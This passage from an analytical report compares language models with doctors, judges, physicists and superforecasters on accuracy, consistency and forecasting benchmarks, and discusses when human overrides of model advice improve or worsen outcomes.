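However, a language model lacks some of a formula's strengths. Its weights haven't been fitted to the outcomes of a particular hospital's patients, and its answer can change when the question is reworded or asked again. It also lacks any information about the patient that nobody has typed in, such as how ill they look. *The 5R's of large language model‐assisted diagnosis* advises hospital doctors not to ask models about their own hospital's guidelines.

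A fact the model was not given can justify overruling it, as with the patient's long flight in the earlier example. Meehl made the same point about formulas, using the example of a man whose broken leg would keep him from the cinema. But extra information does not always help. In the studies that Grove and colleagues combined, clinicians did worse relative to formulas when the evidence included an interview with the patient.

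A model may outperform an expert because it recalled something she doesn't know, drew a better conclusion from facts they both had, or treated similar cases more consistently. The remedy depends on the reason. A reference book or a specialist can fill a gap in her knowledge, while a checklist may be enough to make her more consistent.

### Doctors and a model on the same cases

*Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, *Science*, April 2026) is the most detailed comparison in medicine. It describes six experiments on OpenAI's o1 series, the company's first models to work through a reasoning trace before answering. Five of the experiments tested o1-preview, an early version, on written cases. The table compares o1-preview with doctors who had no AI assistance. The percentages in the third and fourth rows are medians.

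| Written cases | o1-preview | Doctors |
|---|---|---|
| 143 difficult published cases | Listed the right diagnosis in 78.3% | Did worse on a subset of 101 |
| 20 teaching cases, marked on written reasoning | Perfect score in 78 of 80 answers | Perfect score in 28 of 80 answers (senior doctors) |
| 5 cases about what to do next | 89% | 34% |
| 6 unpublished diagnostic cases | 97% | 74% |
| 5 cases about estimating probabilities | About as accurate as GPT-4 | Estimates varied much more |

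The results are more mixed than they appear in the table. In the teaching cases, answers were marked on how fully they set out their reasoning, and a busy doctor may know more than she writes down. In those cases, the model was not reliably better than doctors at listing the dangerous diagnoses that must not be missed. On the six diagnostic cases, the model's adjusted advantage was 20.2 points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.4 to 40.9.

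GPT-4's results help separate the possible explanations. Like o1-preview, GPT-4 had learned from a vast range of medical text, and it scored nearly as well on the six diagnostic cases, at 92 per cent, so broad knowledge may have been enough for diagnosis. On the cases about what to do next, GPT-4 scored only 42 per cent, much closer to the doctors than to o1-preview. o1-preview's reasoning probably explains the difference, although the two models may also differ in what they know. The probability cases suggest consistency as another explanation, because both models' estimates varied much less than the clinicians'.

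The sixth experiment used the records of 76 randomly selected patients from the emergency department of a Boston hospital. o1, GPT-4o and two senior doctors in internal medicine each listed up to five diagnoses at three points in a patient's stay, using only what the record contained by then. Two other senior doctors graded the lists without being told the source. One grader could not tell the source of 83.6 per cent of the lists, and the other could not tell for 94.4 per cent, so a bias for or against AI is unlikely to have affected the grades much. The table shows how often a list included the right diagnosis or something very close to it.

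| Point in the stay | o1 | First doctor | Second doctor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage on arrival | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| Assessment by an emergency doctor | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission to a ward or intensive care | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

Brodeur and colleagues say the gap between o1 and the two doctors was widest at triage, when the least information was available. That is true of the first doctor, but the second trailed o1 by 17.1 points at triage and 19.8 at the next stage. For both doctors, the gap was narrowest at admission.

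Broad knowledge could explain this pattern. A few lines of triage notes may fit dozens of diseases, which favours whoever can recall more of them and knows how common each one is. Later, a scan or blood test may lead everyone to the same diagnosis. The experiment did not test this explanation, which fits the results for only one of the two doctors well. o1 missed 26 per cent fewer diagnoses than the first doctor at triage and 13 per cent fewer at admission, but it missed 34 per cent fewer than the second at triage and 39 per cent fewer at admission. With only two doctors, the difference between these results may just reflect the individuals.

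Everyone in this experiment worked from text, so the doctors could not use what they would have noticed at the bedside. Brodeur and colleagues point out that emergency staff mainly decide how urgent a case is, where the patient should go and what to do immediately. A better list of diagnoses helps only if it changes one of those decisions, and the study did not measure whether patients would have done better. The researchers call for prospective trials, which would follow patients from the time the model gives its advice. Cusacovich and colleagues' randomised study of family doctors came closer to practice because the doctors held live consultations, but its patients were simulated.

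### A stricter test of diagnosis

*Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks* (Rao, Esmail and colleagues, 2026) reached a much less favourable conclusion in the same month. Rao and colleagues tested 21 models on 29 cases from a medical manual, step by step from possible diagnoses to treatment. Mass General Brigham, the hospital group behind the study, reports that every model reached the right final diagnosis more than 90 per cent of the time once it had all the information. The models often failed more than 80 per cent of the time when they had to list possible diagnoses at an earlier stage. Rao and colleagues conclude that models settle on one answer too early, whereas doctors keep several possibilities open.

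The 80 per cent figure depends on strict marking. A model got credit for a question only if its answer included every correct option and no incorrect one. A model that judged each of eight options correctly 82 per cent of the time would get all eight right only about 20 per cent of the time. In the emergency experiment, a list succeeded if it contained the right diagnosis, even alongside wrong ones, so a list that succeeded there could fail under the stricter marking.

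Marking probably does not explain all of the models' weakness at listing possible diagnoses. On a different measure, which put the models' overall accuracy at 81 to 90 per cent, Rao and colleagues still estimated that accuracy was about 21 points lower for these lists than for final diagnoses. But they left the models' optional reasoning settings off, which may have lowered accuracy most on the steps that need reasoning. They also did not give the questions to doctors, so the study cannot show whether doctors would have done better.

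Reviewers of a model's responses to clinicians' notes in African clinics were more positive. According to *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, 83 per cent of the responses considered alternative diagnoses well or rightly endorsed the clinician's own list, while 1.6 per cent had major gaps or misleading information. One omitted a pregnancy test for a 28-year-old woman with pain in the lower right abdomen, which can be a sign of a dangerous pregnancy outside the womb.

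### Models and judges

Consistency matters more in law, where people in the same position are entitled to the same treatment. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. Versions of the case varied in how sympathetic the defendant seemed and whether the lower court had followed precedent. Like law students, the model was strongly influenced by precedent but not by sympathy. The judges showed the opposite pattern. Prompting the model to decide more like a human judge did not work.

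In a second study, *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran used a more routine question that 61 federal judges had answered, about which state's law applies to a lawsuit over a car accident. Wyoming has a firm rule that the law of the state where the accident happened applies. South Dakota has a looser standard under which the law comes from the state most closely connected to the dispute, which the researchers took to be the state where both parties lived. Computertrends' *AI jako soudce* reports that GPT-5 followed the law in every case and the judges did so in 52 per cent.

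Other models' scores suggest that reasoning made the difference. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 followed the law 50 per cent of the time, while o4-mini, a small reasoning model released the same week, did so 79 per cent of the time. GPT-4.1 probably knew at least as much about these doctrines as the smaller model. Consistency alone would not have been enough either, because a model that always chose the law of the place of the accident would be right only half the time.

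Whether GPT-5 judged better than the judges depends on how much discretion the law gives them. Wyoming's rule leaves little, so a judge who departs from it has probably made a mistake. South Dakota's standard leaves some, so a judge who reaches a different answer from the researchers' may be using that discretion reasonably. Posner and Saran suggest that the judges' apparent weakness may be a strength, because people can depart from a rule that would lead to a bad result. The University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* describes a lecture in which Posner argued that models learn the "official story" of law from written opinions, which may leave out what actually influenced the judge's decision.

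This defence is stronger if the judges departed from the law for some purpose, but ordinary error explains their answers at least as well as mercy does. In the accident case they followed the law about as often as if they had chosen at random, and *OpenAI GPT-5 surpasse les juges fédéraux dans une expérience de raisonnement juridique* reports that sympathy for either party did not sway them. They were somewhat more likely to follow Wyoming's rule than South Dakota's standard, as one would expect if they were using discretion, but the difference was not statistically significant.

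Katz and Zamir (2026), in *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, compared three models with laypeople and legal professionals, including judges, in six experiments with about 50,000 decisions. The models' decisions varied much less than the people's. People balanced law and justice, while the models largely ignored justice when told to follow the law and disregarded the rules when told to decide on the basis of justice. The models' strictness was therefore partly a response to the instruction, and a court that wants both considerations weighed cannot assume that a model told to follow the law will weigh both. Developers have since replaced the three models tested, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

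### Research problems

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan et al., 2026) provides some of the clearest evidence of models' breadth. Specialists contributed 50 unpublished physics problems from areas as far apart as fluid flow and black holes. Most would each take a world expert in the relevant area about a day or less, but Chandra and colleagues doubt that any one physicist could attempt more than a fraction of them. GPT-6 Astra solved 49, at an average cost of under $3 each. It still solved 46 without web access. Many of the problems rely on formulas from research papers, so it must have learned much of that literature in training.

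Broad knowledge was not enough for the weaker models, which made mistakes in applying it. One physics problem required adapting a published calculation from five dimensions to four, but Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 used the paper's five-dimensional formulas unchanged.

These problems came with a clear question, but researchers spend much of their time deciding what to try next. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested part of that skill with eight open-ended AI research tasks, such as choosing data to train a model. Models and human experts proposed experiments and interpreted the results, and the same AI system wrote and ran the code for all of them. The score measures efficiency. If the best expert attempt needed 40 hours of computing to reach a result and a model needed 20, the model would score 2.

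Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3 on average (95 per cent confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37) against the best of at least two expert attempts at each task. A run cost about $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert. Broad knowledge probably helped, because most submissions from the more efficient runs combined techniques that other researchers had already published. The researchers found no newly invented component in the 540 model submissions they classified or in the experts' submissions. The older Claude Opus 5.0 did better with more room to reason between experiments, though the gain from the largest reasoning budget could have been due to chance.

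The models were worse than the experts at telling a real improvement from a lucky run. The strongest human researchers first measured how much results varied between identical runs, then ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment. This weakness may matter more outside the test, where a quick and reliable score is seldom available. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four tasks, Opus 5.0's efficiency fell from 1.12 to 0.54 times the experts'. That drop could be due to chance, and the experts in the comparison had been able to use the scores.

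Neither test measured whether a model can pick a problem worth solving. Chandra and colleagues say that, in their experience, current models asked to propose problems dwell on details physicists find uninteresting, and do not readily switch to a simpler question when the original is too hard. They acknowledge that other researchers' experiences may differ.

### When the experts write the answer key

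Chandra and colleagues at first marked several more of Astra's answers wrong. When they consulted the physicists who had contributed those problems, they found subtle errors in the physicists' own solutions, and Astra's answer was right in each case. If four such errors had stayed in the answer key, Astra would have scored 90 per cent instead of 98, and readers would have mistaken the difference for a weakness in the model. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) reports that experts who re-graded other leading physics benchmarks also found broken evaluations.

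A perfect model can't score higher than the share of the answer key that is correct, and a model that repeats the experts' mistakes can score higher than one that avoids them. Researchers naturally recheck only the disputed answers, which corrects some errors but misses any that the model and the experts share. In physics, two independent mistakes would rarely produce the same long number, but an expert and a model could both rely on the same faulty formula in a published paper. A correct number can also come from a bad argument, so *PHYRD* (2026), another physics benchmark, also assesses derivations.

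In medicine and law, an answer often can't be checked by redoing a calculation. On the cases about what to do next, o1-preview scored 89 per cent and doctors 34, measured against an answer key set by the consensus of 25 physicians. The model therefore agreed with the panel far more than practising doctors did. The scores don't show whether those doctors made poor decisions or the panel wanted steps that doctors in a working clinic would skip or not write down.

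Experts may also disagree too much to provide a firm standard. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) compared three people and three models as graders of legal reasoning. On how comprehensive an answer was, agreement was 0.09 among the people and 0.41 among the models, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Each model's grades correlated with the human consensus at only 0.16 to 0.33. The paper concludes that the models were consistent with a pattern they shared rather than with human judgement. But when three people agree this little, even a perfect grader's marks would correlate with their average at only about 0.5, so the models' low correlations partly reflect noise in the human grades.

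A hospital can reduce this problem by checking both the model's and its doctors' answers against something neither of them decides, such as a biopsy or the patient's condition a month later. If it has to rely on a panel, the panel can review a sample of cases where the doctor and model agreed as well as those where they differed, without knowing which answer came from the model. Forecasts of world events need no panel, because they can eventually be checked against what happened.

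## Models against the best human forecasters

Forecasting questions ask about events that haven't happened yet, so the outcome cannot be in a model's training text, as Epoch AI points out. In the 1980s the psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed that respected analysts disagreed radically about where the Cold War was heading, so he collected checkable predictions and waited for the outcomes. In 2005, as Harford recalls in *الذكاء الاصطناعي يستطيع توقّع المستقبل.. فهل نتركه يفعل ذلك؟*, Tetlock reported that the experts had been no more accurate than a chimpanzee throwing darts.

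Researchers use the term "superforecasters" for people who have proven to be among the most accurate forecasters. In a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues, described in the Hindustan Times, superforecasters predicted events 300 days ahead as reliably as regular forecasters did 60 days ahead.

### The Brier score

A single outcome says little about a probability, since an event with a 20 per cent chance should happen one time in five. Researchers therefore average over many questions. The Brier score is the mean squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. For example:

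80 per cent for an event that happens: (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04

30 per cent for an event that does not happen: (0.3 − 0)² = 0.09

The average score is 0.065. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50 per cent gives 0.25. Exaggerating confidence worsens a forecaster's expected score. If an event has a 70 per cent chance of happening, a forecast of 70 per cent has an expected score of 0.21, while a forecast of 100 per cent has an expected score of 0.30.

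The Brier Index converts the Brier score to a scale on which higher is better, using the formula (1 − √Brier score) × 100. The two forecasts above would score 74.5, and always answering 50 per cent would score 50.

### How an AI forecaster works

The simplest systems do little more than ask a model one question. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, runs bots that search the news and then follow a prompt of about 30 lines. The model writes down how much time is left, what will happen if nothing changes, and one scenario for each outcome before it gives a probability. The program repeats this five times and combines the answers. In spring 2026, for the first time, none of these bots reached the top ten in Metaculus's tournament for AI systems, because more elaborate systems had overtaken them.

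One of the strongest forecasting systems comes from Cassi, a British start-up. It first breaks a question into smaller ones. For a question about whether Ukraine will hold a presidential election before a ceasefire, such a system might look into whether the law allows wartime elections and how the ceasefire talks are going. It searches for each answer, discards old or irrelevant material, and has several models make forecasts. Another model then reads their reasoning and produces the final probability.

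Much of the models' advantage comes from how much they can read. Telling the Future (2026), a newsletter by a forecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, describes an agent that interpreted Amharic election results from Ethiopia's electoral board. Its author estimates that a model can do a week of his research in half an hour.

### Parity on ForecastBench

In July 2026 several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The institute (FRI) runs ForecastBench, which regularly puts new questions to AI systems. Half are dataset questions, which a program generates from data series such as share prices, and half are market questions, taken from platforms where people bet on or forecast events.

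Cassi's system ranked highest. If it and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap at least this large in the same direction 41 per cent of the time. For the entries from xAI and Google DeepMind, the figure was 14 to 16 per cent. These results don't prove equal accuracy, because a modest number of questions can fail to reveal a real difference. FRI acknowledges that the results are more consistent with parity than with an AI lead.

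Cassi's system was the first named system to rank above the superforecasters' median on market questions alone. Seventeen entries ranked above the superforecasters on a preliminary leaderboard for dataset questions, but such early leads can disappear. Of four Google DeepMind models that ranked above the superforecasters on that leaderboard in March, only one still did in April.

The superforecasters and the AI systems answered different sets of questions, so FRI adjusts for difficulty when it compares them. On a market question, it subtracts the market's Brier score from the forecaster's. Dominus (2026) reconstructed the calculations in *The Copier Line*. Thirty-nine superforecasters made their forecasts on one day in July 2024. On the 57 market questions from 2024 with known outcomes, they scored 0.0830, beating the market's 0.1003 by 0.0173. Cassi's system beat the market by 0.0220 on later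 questions.

The comparison is fair if beating the market by a given margin is equally hard on both sets. Forecasters generally do better against the market on questions where the price is uncertain, so a different mix of questions could have distorted the comparison. Dominus found that correcting for the mix changed the superforecasters' margin by only 0.0006. The small number of questions is a bigger weakness, because it leaves a wide 95 per cent confidence interval for that margin, from 0.0016 to 0.0354.

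### Good Judgment's reply

Within days, Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, objected in *Not So Fast* that FRI had compared improving AI systems with a human baseline from 2024. Today's superforecasters may be better than those of 2024, because forecasters now use AI for their own research.

The frozen baseline also makes leaderboard scores hard to compare over time. In April the superforecasters led the best AI entrant on market questions by 80.3 to 75.8, and in August Cassi led them by 76.6 to 75.6. The superforecasters' score had dropped 4.7 points although they had made no new forecasts, because FRI's scale moves with the average difficulty of the questions. With the rescaling undone, the best AI entrant still improved, from about 0.0025 worse than the market to 0.022 better.

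The superforecasters also worked largely alone, with little chance to update their forecasts. Good Judgment cites trials in which teams consistently beat individuals. In an earlier critique, *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)*, Good Judgment puts the average at about eight forecasters per question, compared with 16 or more in its smallest commissions. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* raised the opposite objection, that the institute was comparing a single model with the median of a crowd, which usually beats the crowd's individual members. Cassi's system largely meets that objection because it pools several models, but Good Judgment's objection remains, since its superforecasters would normally argue with each other before settling on a number.

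Good Judgment's third complaint is that its clients ask different kinds of questions from ForecastBench's. Two of FRI's examples of market questions are whether Messi will score more World Cup goals than Ronaldo and whether July 2026 will be the warmest on record. Anyone can settle these from a database, while Good Judgment's clients ask about new geopolitical situations and emerging risks. ForecastBench also asks only yes-or-no questions, but many clients need a range, such as how far a price might fall.

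FRI promised a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026, but no results had appeared by early December. Good Judgment warns that results from a round with the old design would also become outdated. It wants continuous forecasting instead, on questions that decision-makers choose.

### Following the market price

Good Judgment's remaining objection is that a system can score well by repeating market prices. ForecastBench supplies a price for each market question, taken ten days before forecasts are due. FRI had reported that forecasts from an older model, GPT-4.5, correlated with these prices at 0.994 and matched them exactly on 26 of 122 questions.

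Dominus examined 423,396 market forecasts to see how much forecasters add to the price. The table gives scores on market questions in August 2026.

| Forecaster | Brier Index |
|---|---|
| FRI's baseline models, without the price | 51.5 |
| FRI's baseline models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Copying the supplied price | 70.9 |
| Copying the price on the day forecasts are due | 72.3 |
| Superforecasters (median forecast) | 75.6 |
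| Cassi's system | 76.6 |

Without the price, the baseline models did barely better than always answering 50 per cent. When given the price, they did worse than if they had just copied it. They lack the tools that tournament entrants are allowed to use, so their score without the price does not show how well Cassi's system would do without it.

Dominus compared 527 forecasters with the market price on the due date. Of these, 442 were significantly less accurate than the market, and none was demonstrably more accurate after Dominus allowed for running 527 tests. Dominus describes this as losing to the price the forecasters were shown, but that price was older and less accurate than the one used in the test. Of the 273 entries on the leaderboard, 204 scored no better than a forecaster that copied the price it was shown.

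Only Cassi's system and the superforecasters came close to beating the market. Before correcting for multiple tests, their p-values were 0.004 and 0.017. Dominus thinks it fair to leave out the correction because other people had named these two beforehand. That is reasonable for the superforecasters, who were the human standard from the start. But FRI singled out Cassi's system because it was already leading on market questions, and the later test probably reused many of the same results. The p-value of 0.004 could therefore understate the role of luck in the system's lead over the market. If the lead is real, however, the system is doing more than copying the market price, since copying could only match the market.

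The superforecasters had the supplied prices too. One wrote, "I think the current market price of 36% is about right." A forecast near the price is also poor evidence of copying, since two good forecasters working independently would often agree. They would agree most on easy questions, and half of the market questions had a price within five points of 0 or 100.

A system's stated reasons sometimes show that it relied on market forecasts. Good Judgment describes a Financial Times test that compared an AI system, the market and superforecasters on the US central bank's interest-rate decisions since November 2024. The AI system did about as well as the market. According to its rationale for one meeting, it had "relied heavily on market-based trackers", and it gave a similar account before the September 2025 decision, when the bank cut rates. Ahead of that cut, the superforecasters held at 100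 per cent for a cut, while the market was in the low 90s and the system was for a while below 90.

Good Judgment takes this as a sign of superior judgement, but the test covers little more than a dozen meetings. If the market says 92 per cent and a forecaster says 100 per cent, her Brier score is 0.0064 better than the market's when she is right and 0.154 worse when she is wrong. She scores better on average only if she is right more than 96 per cent of the time, and a dozen or so decisions are too few to establish that she is.

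The system's rationale was useful because it showed that the system had followed the market. If the rationale had not mentioned the market, a reader still could not have concluded that the forecast was independent, since models' explanations often omit real influences. Comparing forecasts made with and without the market price is a better test of whether a system relies on it. FRI makes this comparison for its baseline models, but has no such pairs of forecasts for the systems that other companies enter.

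A manager who wants the chance of a rate cut loses nothing if the system copies an accurate market price, though she could have looked it up herself. But when she asks whether her main supplier will go bankrupt, there is probably no market price to copy, so a forecasting score the system earned partly by following prices is weaker evidence that its answer is reliable.

### Contests on the same questions

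Metaculus has run a comparison that avoids several of these problems. Ten professional forecasters, chosen for their records, answer the same questions as the bots in the same season. They have three days for each question, see each other's forecasts and can discuss them. The bots cannot see the professionals' forecasts, but they are free to look up a betting market elsewhere.

For a yes-or-no question, Metaculus compares the probabilities that the two teams gave to what actually happened:

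100 × ln(bot team's probability ÷ professionals' probability)

In the second quarter of 2025, the team of ten leading bots averaged −20.03 against the professionals. It would score roughly that if it gave a 65 per cent probability to each outcome that occurred and the professionals gave 80. In spring 2026 the average was −1.25, equivalent to giving 79 per cent. The 95 per cent confidence interval ran from −4.87 to 2.37, or from about 76 to 82 per cent in the same example.

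*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a still closer result for summer, at −0.26. Good Judgment's remark in July that Metaculus's professionals had led every quarter "by a large margin" is therefore out of date. In the individual rankings, professionals still held the top four places and six of the top ten, down from nine in spring. Most bots are much weaker than the leading ones. A team of all 274 scored −12.08, so a manager who buys a forecasting system cannot assume that it performs like the ten bots in the comparison.

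AI systems have also beaten human forecasters in an open contest. In the Metaculus Cup, hundreds of entrants forecast things such as the price of Brent crude and the spread of a hantavirus outbreak. When it ended in September 2026, AI systems took first, second and fifth place. It was the first time an AI system had won. Jeffrey Liang built the winning system in under 150 hours with a couple of thousand dollars of computing and data. It beat four start-ups that had raised over $15 million in total.

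The Cup's human entrants were not necessarily the world's best, and the contest covered only four months. Its scoring rewards entrants whose forecasts are the most accurate for the most time, which should help a program that can revisit every question daily. Telling the Future likens such results to exhibition matches. The Cup is therefore weaker evidence of parity than the professionals' tournament, where the two sides were also close.

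In September, Harford reported that superforecasters scored 68.9 on ForecastBench, the best AI system 68.8 and ordinary people 62.8. Most managers and analysts are not superforecasters, so these systems could help them more than the near-tie with superforecasters suggests. A manager who overrides a leading system on a short-term question is probably relying on it too little, unless she has information the system lacks.

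### Predicting an event and judging a policy

A manager usually wants to know what would happen if she acted, as well as how likely an event is. In November 2026, Scott Alexander used an election to explain the difference between conditional and causal questions on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. The conditional question asks how likely a bad economy is next year if the Democrats win, while the causal question asks whether a Democratic win would make the economy worse. The answers can differ because a bad economy under a Republican president may help the Democrats win and then continue after the election.

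Suppose there is a 40 per cent chance that the economy is already bad on election day. If it is, the Democrats win 70 per cent of the time and the economy is still bad a year later 60 per cent of the time, whoever wins. If it is good, they win 40 per cent of the time and it turns bad 20 per cent of the time, again whoever wins. The chance of a bad economy after a Democratic win is

(0.4 × 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.2) ÷ (0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.4) = 0.42

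After a Republican win, the same calculation gives 0.30. A forecaster who says 42 and 30 per cent has answered both conditional questions correctly. But a voter who read the 12-point gap as the effect of electing Democrats would be wrong, because the election result has no effect in this example. The hospital in the earlier example would have made the same mistake if it had stopped the nurse visits.

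Separate forecasts for a good and a bad starting economy would expose the error, because the winner makes no difference in either case. Experts at FRI suggested to Alexander that AI systems could do this with many factors at once. Ten yes-or-no factors give 1,024 combinations, which is far too many for a team of people but manageable for a model. The method still depends on including every important factor that affects both the decision and the outcome, and more computing power does not reveal which ones are missing. At least one company tries something similar, but no study shows how well it works.

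Conditional forecasts have much less evidence behind them than ordinary ones. About a year earlier, FRI had found that AI systems did significantly worse on them. The experts Alexander consulted expected gradual improvement and thought the systems still trailed top superforecasters. Cassi disagrees. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 461*, it is confident in its conditional forecasts and already sells them to institutions, though sales don't show that the forecasts are accurate. Conditional forecasts also take longer to check, because a forecast of what would follow a Democratic win, for example, can be scored only if the Democrats win.

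Nobody can rerun an election with a different winner to check a causal forecast, so FRI is using Freeciv, a free version of the strategy game Civilization. Researchers can measure a decision's true effect by loading a saved game, changing that decision and playing on many times. They can then measure how much less accurate a model is at judging causes than at predicting events. The gap may be different in the real world, since a game has fixed rules and records every relevant fact.

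### Distant and unusual events

ForecastBench includes questions up to ten years ahead, but most of the questions with known outcomes in April had short horizons. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at the AI company Mantic, thinks people still have an edge over periods of years, but concedes that AI forecasters have not existed long enough for a rigorous test. By the time anyone can score a ten-year forecast, the system that made it will be long obsolete. Developers can instead give a system only old information and ask about events that have since happened. That works over a few months, but a ten-year test would require a capable model trained only on data more than ten years old.

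Good Judgment's Warren Hatch argues that when data is thin and conditions are changing, machines are "backward looking by definition". People also learn from the past, so this is not obviously a weakness of machines alone. Telling the Future argues that people often rely on judgement because analysis would take them too long, and that a model can do the analysis instead, though this helps only if there is something to analyse. Good Judgment says AI has not matched its superforecasters in client work, but it admits the sample is small, and it has a commercial interest in the answer.

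Both human and AI forecasters have done badly at predicting the progress of AI. In summer 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave a 5 per cent chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year, and it did. One such miss is unremarkable, but forecasters have underestimated AI's progress year after year. Some experts treat these misses as a single large error that affects many related questions. Others suspect that the usual method, which starts from historical rates and adjusts a little, fails when the rate is changing.

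Agreement among several systems gives a manager planning around such a change little assurance, since they may all start from the same historical rate. She could ask each one which rate it used and what would make it abandon that rate. More generally, Telling the Future says that people making decisions need to know why something is likely and what would change the odds. A team of superforecasters can take a week and charge more than $10,000 for one forecast, whereas the company FutureSearch takes ten minutes and charges a few dollars, so she can afford to ask again under different assumptions.

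## When an expert and a model together do better or worse

An expert who consults an accurate model still has to decide when to go against it. In the earlier example of 100 yes-or-no questions, the model was right 80 times. The expert overrode it 13 times and finished with 77 right answers, three fewer than the model alone, even though her first answer was right on 13 of the 20 questions the model got wrong.

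### When an override helps

On a yes-or-no question, going against the model either corrects a wrong answer or spoils a right one. The final score is therefore

model's score + right overrides − wrong overrides = 80 + 5 − 8 = 77

Overriding improves on the model only if more than half of the overrides are right. The expert was right in 5 of 13 overrides, or 38 per cent, and needed seven to beat the model.

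The expert alone got 65 of the 100 questions right, and the model got 80. Both were wrong on only seven, so she would have scored 93 if she had known who was right whenever they disagreed. Seven is the number to expect if their errors are unrelated (35 per cent of the model's 20 errors). If they shared more errors, her best possible score would be lower, even if their individual scores stayed the same.

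| Both wrong | Only the expert right | Only the model right | Expert right in disputes | Best possible score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 13 | 28 | 32% | 93 |
| 12 | 8 | 23 | 26% | 88 |
| 16 | 4 | 19 | 17% | 84 |
| 20 | 0 | 15 | 0% | 80 |

With more than two possible answers, an override can also replace one wrong answer with another, which leaves accuracy unchanged. Overrides then improve accuracy as long as more of them correct a wrong answer than discard a right one. The rule also treats all errors as equally harmful. When a missed clot is much worse than a needless scan, the referral threshold described earlier applies instead. A physician may then be right to order scans against the model's advice even if most of them find no clot.

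### What it takes to beat both

In 2024 Vaccaro and colleagues combined 106 experiments that compared people, AI systems and the two together. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone. It tended to beat both when the people were more accurate than the system on their own. Part of the reason is that, on yes-or-no questions, whoever is more accurate overall is right in most disagreements. An expert who is less accurate than the model therefore has to pick out the minority of disagreements in which she is right to improve on the model's answers.

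Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other*, work out the exact conditions for complementarity, which they call synergy. If the person never departs from an answer that she and the model share, the pair beats both of them if and only if two inequalities hold:

cases where she rightly keeps her answer > cases where she wrongly keeps it

cases where she rightly switches > cases where she wrongly switches

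In the example, the first inequality fails (5 against 8), so the pair does not beat the model, but the second holds (20 against 8), so the pair beats the expert. When the model is more accurate than the expert, the second inequality holds whenever the first does. If the expert sometimes abandons an answer that the model shares, each inequality must hold by more than the net number of right answers lost this way.

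Campagner and colleagues applied these conditions to seven studies in which doctors made a diagnosis, saw advice from an AI system and decided again. The systems classified images and recordings, and in five of the studies researchers simulated the advice. The last column of the table, calculated from the paper's counts, covers cases where the doctor and the system disagreed and the doctor kept their first answer.

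| What doctors judged | Doctors alone | AI alone | Together | Overrides that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bleeding risk in bowel videos | 73% | 83% | 78% | 39% |
| Heart tracings | 59% | 70% | 66% | 41% |
| Knee scans | 76% | 80% | 77% | 46% |
| Inflammation in the small bowel | 78% | 81% | 80% | 49% |
| Ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 59% |
| Growths in the large bowel | 77% | 73% | 80% | 79% |
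| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 83% |

The pair did better than both in the three studies where most overrides were right.

### Rejecting good advice

Campagner and colleagues attribute the four failures to a "dominance trap", in which a strong system discourages doctors from correcting it. But their own counts suggest that doctors lost far more by rejecting the system's correct advice than by accepting its errors. Across the four studies, doctors kept 1,339 wrong answers against correct advice and gave up 169 right answers for incorrect advice. They switched only 34 per cent of the time when they were wrong and the system was right. They corrected most of the system's errors that they had the knowledge to correct, keeping their answer 86 per cent of the time when they were right and the system was wrong.

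This is underreliance, and psychologists have proposed several reasons for it. One is that people give their own opinion more weight because they know the reasons behind it, but often don't know an adviser's reasons. In 2015 Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found that people who had watched a formula make forecasting errors became less willing to use it, even when they had seen it outperform a person. All seven studies also asked doctors for a first answer, which may have anchored them to it.

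A doctor can also fail to benefit from a model without rejecting its advice. In a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues, 50 physicians worked through up to six written cases, some with a language model and some without. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, the median score was 76 per cent with the model and 74 per cent without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the unaided group.

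One proposed explanation is that the doctors lacked experience in prompting. A doctor who asks only what might cause a raised liver enzyme never sees the diagnosis the model would have given from the full case. She needs to consult the model differently, whereas a doctor who dismisses a correct diagnosis from the model needs a better way to judge the model's answers.

### Combining two judgements

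A fixed formula can also combine the expert's judgement with the model's, so that nobody has to decide when to override. In *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026) tried this on 30 American technology projects that were raising money on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter. Language models, 346 managers and three investors with MBAs received the same information and predicted, for many pairs of projects, which would raise more. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, ordered about 79 per cent of pairs correctly, and the best human, one of the investors, ordered roughly 60 per cent correctly.

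The model's ranking scored 0.74 and the investor's 0.45, on a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 means no relationship with the outcome. Combining the two rankings gave 0.67, so adding the investor made the model's forecast worse. Csaszar and colleagues warn of an "augmentation trap", in which a company puts a person in charge of the final decision even though the model's judgements are already much better than the person's.

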